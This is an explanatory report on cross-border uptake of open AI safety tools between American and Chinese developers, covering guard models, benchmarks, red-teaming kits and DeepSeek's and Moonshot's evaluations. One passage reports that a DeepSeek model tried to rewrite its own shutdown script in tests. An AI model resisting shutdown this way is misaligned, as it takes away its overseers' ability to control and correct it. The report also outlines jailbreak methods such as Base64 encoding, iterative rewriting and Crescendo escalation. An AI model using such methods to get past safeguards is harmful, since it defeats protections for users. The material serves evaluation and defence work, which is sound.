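# Cross-border uptake of open safety tools between American and Chinese AI developers

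## What are open safety tools, and what counts as uptake?

An open safety tool is a publicly downloadable model, dataset, benchmark or program used to test, filter, train or inspect AI models for safety. Most of these tools deal with large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Companies, universities and research institutes in the United States and China publish them on GitHub, where programmers share code, and on Hugging Face, an American site that hosts models and datasets. The tools are usually free to download, and users rarely have to tell the publisher what they want them for, so the tools cross borders easily and their use is hard to trace.

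Governments have a reason to follow this uptake because shared tools may give rival countries common measures of risk without an agreement. If laboratories in Shanghai and San Francisco both report how often their models comply with the same list of harmful requests, officials in either country can compare the results.

### Kinds of tool

A guard model is a classifier that reads a user's prompt or a model's answer and labels it safe or unsafe. A company can put one in front of a chatbot to stop dangerous requests and behind it to catch dangerous answers. Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library for running guard models, explains on its page *Llama Guard* that the model can check a prompt alone or an answer in the context of its prompt. Meta distributes Llama Guard under its own Llama Community License, and users must obtain access on Hugging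 Face before downloading it. Alibaba's Qwen team released a Chinese counterpart, Qwen3Guard, in 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that permits commercial use and modification with few conditions.

A judge is a model that researchers use to decide automatically whether an answer is harmful, so that they can count results. Judges and guard models differ more in purpose than in construction, and researchers often use a guard model as a judge. In the United States, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) released a classifier in February 2024 that was made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2, which means training an existing model further on new examples. In China, *ShieldLM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-14B-Chat on about 13,000 question-and-answer pairs in Chinese and English. The resulting model, which the Tsinghua-led team published on GitHub, gives a label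 and then a written explanation. Users can also supply their own rules about what counts as unsafe.

Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and a red-teaming kit is software that sends adversarial prompts to a model and records its responses. The American chip company NVIDIA develops one called garak, which was first released in June 2023 and carries the Apache 2.0 licence. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) describe how a run works in their paper *garak*. The user connects the kit to a target model, and small programs called probes send it prompts. Each probe tests for one weakness, such as writing malware on request or repeating private training data. Optional "buffs" paraphrase or encode the prompts to test whether disguising them helps. Detectors then check the answers for signs of failure, some by searching for keywords and others with a classifier.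 The kit now has more than 190 probes, according to *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, its page on PyPI, the main download site for Python software.

Microsoft (2024) released a second American kit, PyRIT, on 22 February 2024, and the software index Ecosyste.ms lists it under the permissive MIT licence. PyRIT can run an attack over several turns, scoring each answer and using the score to compose the next prompt. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft's red team used PyRIT to generate and score several thousand malicious prompts in hours instead of weeks. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese kit from Tsinghua and Beihang universities, followed in February 2025. It combines 13 attack methods, 16 defences and seven scoring methods in one free package on GitHub.

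Safety datasets are collections of prompts, answers or labels that developers can train models on. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, published WildJailbreak in 2024. It includes plainly harmful requests and adversarial ones designed to trick a model into complying. Researchers at Peking University published BeaverTails in 2023, which contains human judgements of whether a model's answers to adversarial questions were safe. Its licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, forbids commercial use.

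A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. HarmBench, which also supplies a judge, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety and several American universities released it under the MIT licence. The Chinese SafetyBench, which a Tsinghua group published in 2023, consists of 11,435 multiple-choice questions about safety. It measures whether a model can recognise the safe option, while HarmBench measures whether a model carries out a harmful request, so good results on one may not carry over to the other. Datasets and benchmarks overlap in practice, because many datasets include a part reserved for testing.

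The last kind of tool is used to study a model's internal workings. An LLM processes text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a single number rarely corresponds to a single idea. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites these activations as a few active features out of many, so that people can interpret them. In the basic design, the SAE turns an activation *x* into features *f* by computing *f* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned in training and ReLU sets every negative value to zero. A second step computes an approximation of *x* from *f*. Training penalises both errors in this approximation and feature activity, and the penalty on activity pushes most features to zero. Researchers can then guess what a feature represents from the texts that activate it.

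Training SAEs is expensive, so some groups publish suites of SAEs that cover many layers of one or more models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for Google's Gemma 2 models. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes a suite of 256 SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai released on Hugging Face in October 2024.

### How the scores work

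Papers on guard models report precision, recall and F1. Suppose a tester gives a guard model 100 prompts, of which 20 are harmful. The guard model flags 25 prompts, and 15 of those are harmful.

- Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful: 15 ÷ 25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the model flagged: 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 ÷ (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67, which most papers would print as 66.7.

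Accuracy alone would be a poor measure here. A guard model that never flagged anything would classify 80 of the 100 prompts correctly but catch none of the harmful ones, so its F1 score would be zero.

F1 also depends on which class the tester is trying to find. For *ShieldLM*, Zhang and colleagues tested the first Llama Guard on about 1,800 pairs from BeaverTails. It scored 65.7 at finding safe answers and 52.1 at finding unsafe ones. F1 also depends on how the dataset defines "unsafe". Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which users can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). In the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis dataset, but 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation dataset. A low F1 for a foreign guard model may therefore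 reflect a different definition of harm rather than a worse classifier.

Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules, measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an answer a judge marks as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues define it as the average over *N* test cases, each scored 1 if the judge marks the attack as successful and 0 if not. In the example, if the tester sends the 20 harmful prompts to a chatbot and a judge marks 6 of the answers as harmful, the attack success rate is 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. If a stricter judge marks 9 of the same answers as harmful, the rate rises to 45% without any change in the chatbot.

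Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer could also shift the success rate by up to 30% under an older scoring method that searched for set phrases, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). Their judge counts a clear attempt as a success even if the result would not work, such as malicious code with a bug. Laboratories can compare their rates only if they use the same requests, settings and judge, which gives researchers a practical reason to adopt a well-known judge wherever it comes from.

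### Four levels of uptake

"Use" can mean anything from a row in a table to a filter that checks millions of conversations. This report sorts uses into four levels, from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What the adopter does | What would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Sets its own tool beside the foreign one and reports both scores | A results table in a paper or technical report |
| Tested with | Measures its own model with a foreign benchmark, kit or judge | The evaluation section of a report or model card |
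| Trained with | Puts foreign data, or a foreign tool's labels, into the training of its own model | A description of the training data, published training code or a model tree |
| Deployed | Runs the foreign tool in a service that people use | Product documentation, a company statement or an outside audit |

A model card is the document that describes a released model, its training and its tests. A model tree is Hugging Face's record of how models derive from one another through fine-tuning, quantisation (compression) or merging. This record relies largely on what uploaders declare.

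Chinese work includes examples of the first three levels. The ShieldLM team compared its judge with Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2. For *AISafetyLab*, Zhang and colleagues tested attacks and defences with 50 instructions from HarmBench and used Llama Guard 3 to score the answers. The Qwen team trained a small model on responses to prompts from WildJailbreak. The clearest example of deployment is domestic. Qwen states in its Chinese-language announcement that Qwen3Guard powers Alibaba Cloud's AI guardrail service. Proving cross-border deployment would require a similar statement, such as one from an American cloud company about a Chinese guard model.

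Documentation and catalogue listings do not prove that a tool has been deployed. Mozilla.ai's page *Qwen3 Guard* explains how to run the Chinese model through an American library, which makes adoption easier but does not show that any company has deployed it. A listing is even weaker evidence. The OECD's entry *garak*, in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, shows that an intergovernmental body thought the tool worth recording, but not who runs it.

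A baseline, an existing system included for comparison, is weaker evidence of uptake than a training ingredient because the finished product does not depend on it. If the ShieldLM team had left Llama Guard out of its tables, ShieldLM would work the same. Without WildJailbreak, the Qwen team would have needed other prompts, and its model would have learned from different examples. Researchers also have reasons for choosing a baseline besides its usefulness to them. Reviewers expect a comparison with well-known rivals, and a low-scoring rival makes the new tool look good.

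Sometimes a team may not even run the baseline. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares how well guard models detect refusals. For WildGuard, an American model, it gives F1 scores but leaves precision and recall blank. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen team copied the scores from an earlier paper.

Evidence of training also has limits. Alibaba's Qwen team drew about 20,000 training samples from the WildJailbreak prompts for a version of Qwen3-4B built to demonstrate Qwen3Guard as a training signal. This is documented use by a major company, but it does not establish that Alibaba trained its larger commercial models on the same prompts.

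### Who the adopter is

The same level of uptake means different things for different kinds of organisation. Frontier companies, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China or OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, build the most capable models and serve them to the public. State-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, do government-supported research and can influence national testing practice, while university groups mostly write papers.

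A university's use of a tool is weak evidence that companies use it. A doctoral student can download a guard model and finish an experiment with it in a week. A company that wants the same model in a product has to consider its licence, speed, running cost and fit with local law, and may already have a private alternative. In the AISafetyLab experiments, for example, researchers attacked Vicuna-7B, an older open model that they chose because its safety was weak. The results are evidence of research habits at Tsinghua and Beihang, but no evidence of how Alibaba or DeepSeek test their models. Academics also have to name their tools so that others can repeat the work, while companies can leave theirs out, so a simple count of papers will overstate the universities' share of all use.

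Papers often involve several institutions. Llama Scope has authors from Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. One of HarmBench's twelve authors worked at Microsoft, but that does not mean Microsoft adopted HarmBench. Evidence that a company has adopted a tool has to come from its own models, products or statements.

### Which country a tool belongs to

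Many tools have mixed origins, so identifying cross-border uptake requires a rule for assigning each tool to a country. The most workable rule assigns a tool to the country of the organisation that built and released it, and records the underlying model and data separately. Under this rule, Llama Scope is a Chinese tool for an American model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and an American who uses it has taken up Chinese safety work. When the Fudan group chose Llama-3.1-8B, it adopted an American model but not an American safety tool, because the model is a general-purpose LLM.

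A subsidiary's tools are classified by the parent company's home country. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it, so Gemma Scope counts as American. The garak paper lists authors at the IT University of Copenhagen as well as at American institutions, but garak counts as American because NVIDIA develops it. The authors' citizenship and the website that hosts the files don't affect the classification.

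The rule also applies to tools that contain other tools. AISafetyLab is a Chinese kit, but it includes scorers that run the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, so building it counts as uptake of two American tools. BeaverTails contains answers from Stanford University's Alpaca-7B model, but it is a Chinese dataset because researchers in Beijing collected and labelled it. The ShieldLM team is also Chinese, so drawing its English questions from BeaverTails was not cross-border uptake. A tool that American and Chinese institutions release together is best treated as joint, and its use in either country is not evidence of cross-border uptake.

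## Do Chinese developers test their models with Western benchmarks and red-teaming kits?

At least two leading Chinese developers have tested their models with Western safety tools. DeepSeek published scores for its R1 model on five Western safety benchmarks, although its own staff can be shown to have run only one of them. Moonshot AI tested its Kimi K2 model with Promptfoo, an American red-teaming kit. Both companies described the tests in their own technical reports, so both are documented cases of uptake at the "tested with" level.

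### DeepSeek-R1 and six public benchmarks

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Anyone can download its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In the revised version of its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company gives results on six public safety benchmarks and compares R1 with American models and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

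| Benchmark | What it tests | Where its makers worked | Who ran it for R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Safety Tests (SST) | Plainly dangerous requests in five areas, such as fraud and suicide | Britain and the United States | Stanford |
| BBQ | Social bias, including bias by age, religion and nationality | United States (New York University) | Stanford |
| Anthropic Red Team (ART) | Attacks that people wrote against Anthropic's models | United States (Anthropic) | Stanford |
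| XSTest | Refusal of harmful requests without refusal of harmless ones | Italy, Britain and the United States | Stanford |
| Do-Not-Answer | Requests that a model should decline, in 12 categories of harm | United Arab Emirates and Australia | DeepSeek |
| HarmBench | Compliance with harmful requests, including requests for copyrighted text | United States | DeepSeek |

Five of the six benchmarks are Western. The other, Do-Not-Answer, comes from outside China, the United States and Europe. The benchmarks measure different things. BBQ gives a model a short scene involving people from two social groups and asks a question that the scene may not answer. If it doesn't, a biased model relies on a stereotype instead of saying that the answer can't be determined. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

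In April 2025, DeepSeek copied four of the six results from the safety leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford University platform that runs many models through the same tests and publishes the scores. Stanford did the testing for those four. DeepSeek's staff ran the other two benchmarks, Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench, themselves. HarmBench is the only Western benchmark that the company demonstrably ran on R1.

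DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks also suggests that Stanford influenced it. All five benchmarks in HELM's safety leaderboard are among the six that DeepSeek used. DeepSeek therefore reported R1's safety largely on benchmarks that an American university had selected, although Stanford did little of the testing itself.

The table below gives DeepSeek's published scores as percentages, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. The figures in brackets are scores without DeepSeek's "risk control system", an external filter that checks conversations on its official service.

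| Benchmark | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | o1 (OpenAI) | GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1, reasoning hidden | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 100.0 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.5 |
| BBQ | 92.1 | 97.3 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| ART | 99.7 | 98.3 | 99.1 | 99.6 | 97.1 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| XSTest | 96.4 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 97.9 | 97.1 | 94.4 | 95.3 |
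| Do-Not-Answer | 95.9 | 86.2 | 90.6 | 95.9 | 95.6 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| HarmBench | 83.3 | 84.0 | 72.7 | 83.0 | 96.0 (67.0) | 96.3 (58.0) | 89.3 (35.0) |
| Average | 94.6 | 93.6 | 92.2 | 95.3 | 96.3 (91.5) | 96.0 (89.7) | 95.0 (85.9) |

R1's average is slightly above those of the three American models with the filter, but the lowest in the table without it. The whole difference comes from HarmBench, the only benchmark for which DeepSeek gives a separate unfiltered score. Removing the filter lowers R1's HarmBench score by 54.3 points, which lowers its average across the six benchmarks by about nine points.

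HarmBench is also the only one of the six benchmarks that clearly separates the models, with scores from 35.0 to 96.3. Every model scores above 92 on the four benchmarks from HELM, so a developer learns little from them about which model is safer. R1's unfiltered HarmBench score rises from 35.0 to 58.0 when its reasoning is hidden, which suggests that some of the harmful material appears in its reasoning but not in its final answer.

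DeepSeek attributes R1's weakness on HarmBench to prompts involving intellectual property. When asked for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", for instance, R1 does not refuse, and the judge marks the reply as unsafe. This can explain only part of the 65 points that R1 lost without the filter. Of HarmBench's 400 text behaviours, 100 concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the full text set and weighted every item equally, failing all the copyright items would lower R1's score by 25 points, and at least 40 points would have to come from other kinds of harm. Copyright could account for all of the 10.7 points that R1 lost with the filter on.

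DeepSeek also changed how HarmBench scores answers. Its staff found the benchmark's usual judge, a model with 13 billion parameters, too small to be reliable and replaced it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also counted any refusal by a filter as a safe response. These changes make DeepSeek's scores hard to compare with HarmBench results from other laboratories, although the models in its own table can still be compared with each other.

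The replacement judge, GPT-4o, was also American, but OpenAI offered it as a commercial service rather than a download, so it was not an open safety tool. The difference matters in China because a downloaded benchmark or judge keeps working whether or not its publisher serves Chinese customers. DeepSeek notes elsewhere in the report that OpenAI's o1 API was difficult to access from the mainland, and it relied on OpenAI's published o1 scores for its general capability tests.

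### DeepSeek's filter and its private tests

After each round of conversation, DeepSeek's risk control system compares the user's message with a list of keywords that often appear in risky exchanges. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 lists the numbers of any standards the answer violates, and the system then decides whether to retract the answer.

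Some of the standards, such as the rules against advice on making weapons or committing fraud, would fit an American service. Others reflect where DeepSeek operates. Answers must comply with local policies and laws and must not explain how to get around network restrictions. DeepSeek does not describe using a foreign guard model in this process. The R1 report therefore documents Western tools in DeepSeek's testing and a domestic system in its deployment.

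The company also wrote its own safety test. Its staff divided risks into 28 subcategories, wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions. They said results from public datasets were hard to compare because the datasets covered different areas, sorted risks differently, and varied in language, size and scoring method. GPT-4o was again the judge, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on more than 95% of a sample.

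DeepSeek also tested these questions in combination with prompts from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. The table shows what percentage of answers GPT-4o marked as unsafe and what percentage it marked as refusals. The remaining answers were safe and informative.

| Model | Unsafe, plain question | Refused, plain question | Unsafe, with jailbreak | Refused, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
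| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 3.6 | 26.2 | 21.9 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 50.4 | 12.1 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 17.1 | 30.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8 | 5.4 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6 | 8.1 | 36.4 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 5.3 | 25.4 | 2.3 | 46.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25.2 | 5.6 | 85.9 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5 | 27.3 | 4.3 | 87.3 |

R1 looks much less safe in these results than on most of the public benchmarks. Jailbreaks raised its unsafe rate from about a quarter of answers to 86%. The filter brought the rate down to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer. But people who download R1 don't get the filter, and DeepSeek advises developers who build services on the model to add a similar one.

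DeepSeek extended the same questions to 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions. Safe answers earned five points, refusals four and unsafe answers none. With the filter, R1 earned 85.9% of the possible points, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without it, R1 earned 74.2%, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. DeepSeek could not have made this comparison with the six public benchmarks because their original versions are in English.

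### Moonshot's use of Promptfoo

The evidence that Moonshot ran a Western tool itself is more direct. In July 2025 the Beijing company, which makes the Kimi chatbot, released Kimi K2, a downloadable model with a trillion parameters. The Kimi Team's paper *Kimi K2* (2025) names Promptfoo as the program Moonshot's researchers used to generate adversarial prompts and analyse the responses. They tested K2 alongside its Chinese competitors DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

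A Promptfoo test pairs a "plugin", which sets the kind of harm, with a "strategy", which sets how the attack delivers the request. Moonshot chose plugins in five groups: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. Its strategies included sending the request unchanged and encoding it in Base64, which writes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. It also used iterative jailbreaks, in which the software keeps rewriting a request to find a version that succeeds, and Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns.

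Moonshot generated three prompts for each pairing, or six if the plugin worked in both Chinese and English. A single human reviewer then checked all the results in each test set. The table gives the passing rates under the iterative jailbreak, where a higher percentage means the model resisted more often.

| Plugin group | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 92.2 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 74.5 |
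| Crime | 57.6 | 21.2 | 25.8 | 53.0 |
| Misinformation | 64.0 | 54.0 | 84.1 | 69.8 |
| Privacy | 76.7 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Security | 43.9 | 61.0 | 43.9 | 78.0 |

K2 did best on harmful content and crime, worst on privacy, and no better than R1 on security. Moonshot published results unfavourable to its own model, which makes it less likely that the company chose Promptfoo just to advertise K2.

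The samples were small, however. The crime group has 11 plugins, and six prompts for each would make 66, which fits the published percentages. On that count, K2 passed 38 prompts and Qwen3 passed 35, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V3 passed only 14, and a gap that wide is less likely to be chance.

Moonshot's researchers point out other weaknesses. Human review is partly subjective, and some plugins test the misuse of external tools, which suits an AI agent better than a model that only produces text. A prompt can also lose its original meaning after several rounds of rewriting, so the model may "pass" because the request is no longer harmful.

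Through Promptfoo, Moonshot also used small samples from other foreign tests. It switched on plugins named after HarmBench, Do-Not-Answer and CyberSecEval, a collection of cybersecurity tests from Meta. The stated method gives three or six prompts per strategy for each plugin, while the full HarmBench has 510 behaviours. The evidence shows that Moonshot adopted Promptfoo, but it would be misleading to say that it tested K2 on HarmBench.

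Moonshot's general testing also draws on Western software. The company measured the abilities of K2's base model, the version before fine-tuning, with an internal framework derived from the LM Evaluation Harness, an open program from the research group EleutherAI. The harness isn't a safety tool, but since Moonshot already builds on Western testing software, it has little reason to avoid a Western red-teaming kit.

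The K2 evidence dates from July 2025, and Moonshot may have changed its methods since then. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the announcement of its next-generation model, leaves the details of its evaluations to a separate technical report.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3's hacking abilities and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This does not count as uptake by Moonshot, because Moonshot did not choose or run the tests.

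### Other developers, Inspect and Petri

Alibaba's models appear in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's tables, but other organisations put them there. Alibaba's own documented uptake, both "tested with" and "trained with", comes from its 2025 work on Qwen3Guard, which does not show how the company tests its main Qwen models before release.

In 2025, Zhipu AI, a Beijing company with roots at Tsinghua University, published results for its GLM-4.5 model on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice benchmark from a Tsinghua group. This shows that a Chinese developer can publish a recognisable safety score without a Western benchmark.

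DeepSeek and Moonshot are documented users of Western safety tools, but two cases are too few to establish that the practice is standard among Chinese companies. The companies differ in size, products and customers, so a claim that MiniMax, ByteDance, Tencent or StepFun uses such a tool would need support from that company's own reports or model cards.

Neither company mentions Inspect or Petri, two of the best-known Western testing tools, in its account. Britain's AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free framework, in 2024. Users build a test from a dataset, a procedure for getting answers and a scoring method. Anthropic's Petri automates longer tests, in which one model acts as an auditor and leads the target model through invented situations. Another model then scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception.

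Petri is missing because Anthropic released it in October 2025, three months after Moonshot published its K2 results and six months after DeepSeek recorded its scores from HELM. Inspect was available to both companies, but they describe other methods in their safety evaluations. Either company may have used Inspect or Petri in later work or unpublished tests.

### Frontier risk evaluations and DeepSeek's 2026 policy

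Most of the tests described so far check whether a model produces harmful content. Frontier risk evaluations cover rarer and more serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model that escapes human control. In July 2025, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published a large evaluation of this kind, which tested Chinese and American models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication.

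The laboratory's tests included questions from WMDP, an American benchmark led by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. This is uptake at the "tested with" level by a state-backed laboratory. Tests of dangerous knowledge should cross the border more easily than tests of content, because virology questions have the same correct answers in China and the United States, unlike questions about acceptable political speech.

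The laboratory has also influenced DeepSeek's own rules. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy refers to red-line categories from the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0. The Shanghai laboratory wrote that framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. DeepSeek therefore used a Chinese source to define unacceptable risk, but it could still measure the risks with American benchmarks, because the framework is not a testing tool.

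The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, 赵 (2026) reported for the Beijing News that evaluators must determine what the model can do in each area, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

DeepSeek then sorts the model into one of three tiers by comparing it with other models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model in the lowest tier is weaker than the strongest downloadable model in the area concerned, and DeepSeek can release its weights after standard checks. A model in the middle tier matches or exceeds that downloadable model, so it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. A model in the top tier reaches the level of the leading closed systems,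 and DeepSeek can release its weights only with documented evidence that it is far enough below DeepSeek's red lines.

An internal ethics committee of at least seven people gives the approval. Its members include managers, lawyers and safety staff, 刘 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* for the business news outlet Yicai.

This arrangement gives DeepSeek a practical reason to use tests that work on foreign models. To place a model in a tier, it must measure the leading closed systems in the same way, and several of them are American. Benchmarks with published results for American models would save it work. However, the news accounts of the policy don't mention any benchmarks, so DeepSeek's use of Western tests under it is an inference.

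If DeepSeek plans to release a model for download, it must also test the model without the safeguards of its online service. These safeguards can greatly affect results. R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench with the filter and 35.0 without it. According to ChinaTechNews, about a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

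The policy may produce better evidence of uptake, because it requires future DeepSeek model cards to state which risks the company evaluated and why it approved the release. However, DeepSeek has not promised to publish its full analyses for its most capable models. In September 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had completed a frontier risk evaluation but had not disclosed its scope or timing. That evaluation may have used Western tests, Chinese tests or both.

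### Why Chinese evaluators also write their own tests

Chinese law gives developers a reason to look beyond Western benchmarks. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must meet national security requirements, and in February 2024 the standards committee TC260 set out how to check compliance in a document called TC260-003. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Some, such as discrimination and privacy violations, would be familiar to an American evaluator, but the first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", including anything the authorities consider a threat to state power or national unity.

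A developer could not use HarmBench or XSTest to show compliance with TC260-003. The standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. HarmBench has no items written for the first group of risks. It has 100 behaviours about copyright, many of them requests for song lyrics or passages from books, which reflect the priorities of its American makers.

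Chinese evaluators have built benchmarks around the national list. Researchers at China Unicom, a state-owned telecommunications company, released CHiSafetyBench in 2024. It has five risk areas and 31 categories, the same numbers as TC260-003. Its multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise risky content in Chinese, and its open questions test whether it declines risky requests. A group led from Beihang University followed in 2025 with CNSafe, which it used to test DeepSeek's models in Chinese and English. It also made a harder version of CNSafe by adding jailbreaks.

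Both teams criticized existing tests for mostly using English and not following Chinese requirements. The companies' own reports support this criticism. Moonshot found that some Promptfoo plugins worked only in English. DeepSeek wrote its private questions in Chinese and then translated them into English, and its filter includes a standard on local policies and laws.

DeepSeek used HarmBench, HELM's results and its own Chinese questions in the same report because they met different needs, so the use of Chinese tests does not mean that they are displacing Western ones. The public benchmarks let DeepSeek compare its models with Claude and GPT-4o in a way that foreign readers could recognise, while its private questions covered risks and languages that the public benchmarks left out. A company can meet the national requirements without publishing any scores, so technical reports written for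 an international audience probably make Western benchmarks look more important to Chinese developers than they are in daily work.

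## What did Chinese guard models take from Western ones?

Chinese guard models take their basic design, most of their English tests and some of their training material from Western work. But their developers have mostly kept control of the labels, which determine what a guard model treats as harmful. In the best-documented example, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the developers compared their model with seven American guard models and tested it largely on Western datasets, but used Alibaba's own models to label its training data.

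### How Alibaba built Qwen3Guard

The Qwen team built Qwen3Guard on its own Qwen3 chat models, in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the training set has more than 1.19 million labelled samples, of which about 41% are prompts and 59% are answers. Chinese makes up about 27% of the samples and English 22%. Alibaba's translation model, Qwen-MT, translated samples into 15 more languages.

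The team first wrote a safety policy with nine categories of harm: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright violation and, for prompts only, jailbreaks. It collected example prompts for each category and had language models write more. This approach follows Self-Instruct, a general method that a team led by the University of Washington developed for generating training data. Some prompts came in pairs, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model would not learn to treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

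Safety-trained models rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated them with models that lack this training, such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base. It also collected reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen models, because a guard model may have to check a chatbot's intermediate steps as well as its final answer.

Several Qwen models then labelled the samples and voted on the result. Their joint labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a smaller human-labelled set. The team does not mention using a Western guard model or dataset in this process. However, some of the samples had human labels, and the team warns that Qwen3Guard may reflect the biases of its unnamed "source datasets". Some of the 1.19 million samples may therefore be Western, but this is undocumented.

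The "controversial" label needed a separate procedure because few samples had it:

1. The team split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. It trained two classifiers on half A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, which made one strict and the other loose.
3. Both classifiers labelled half B. If they disagreed about a sample, it became "controversial".
4. The team then trained classifiers on half B and used them to label half A.

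The team's account of the second step contradicts itself. It found that doubling the share of safe examples made a classifier more permissive, but it then describes the strict classifier as the one with extra safe examples. However, the method only needs two classifiers that differ in strictness.

Qwen3Guard's most distinctive label, "controversial", came from another Chinese guard model. The Qwen team credits the idea to ShieldLM, a Tsinghua-led model from 2024. ShieldLM's developers, Zhang and colleagues, had checked 50 answers on which GPT-4 disagreed with human labels and found that 42% were open to dispute. They therefore asked annotators to mark disputed answers as controversial and write two rules for each, a strict one under which the answer was unsafe and a loose one under which it was safe. Alibaba replaced these handwritten rules with disagreement between classifiers.

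The label improved Qwen3Guard's results on Western datasets that define harm differently. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 86.1 on NVIDIA's Aegis without the label and 90.9 with it in strict mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its score rose from 70.2 without the label to 80.2 with it in loose mode.

Qwen3Guard comes in two variants. The generative variant reads a complete prompt or answer and generates a label and a category of harm. For answers, it also labels whether the chatbot refused the request. The streaming variant checks an answer while the chatbot is still writing it. It adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model. One classifies the prompt, and the other classifies each new token of the answer.

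To train the streaming variant, the team had to find the token where each harmful answer became harmful. It cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it. If the generative variant judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, the token became a candidate. A model can add a harmful ending to a harmless beginning, so Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, then judged only the text up to that token. The first token to fail both checks marked the start of the harmful content.

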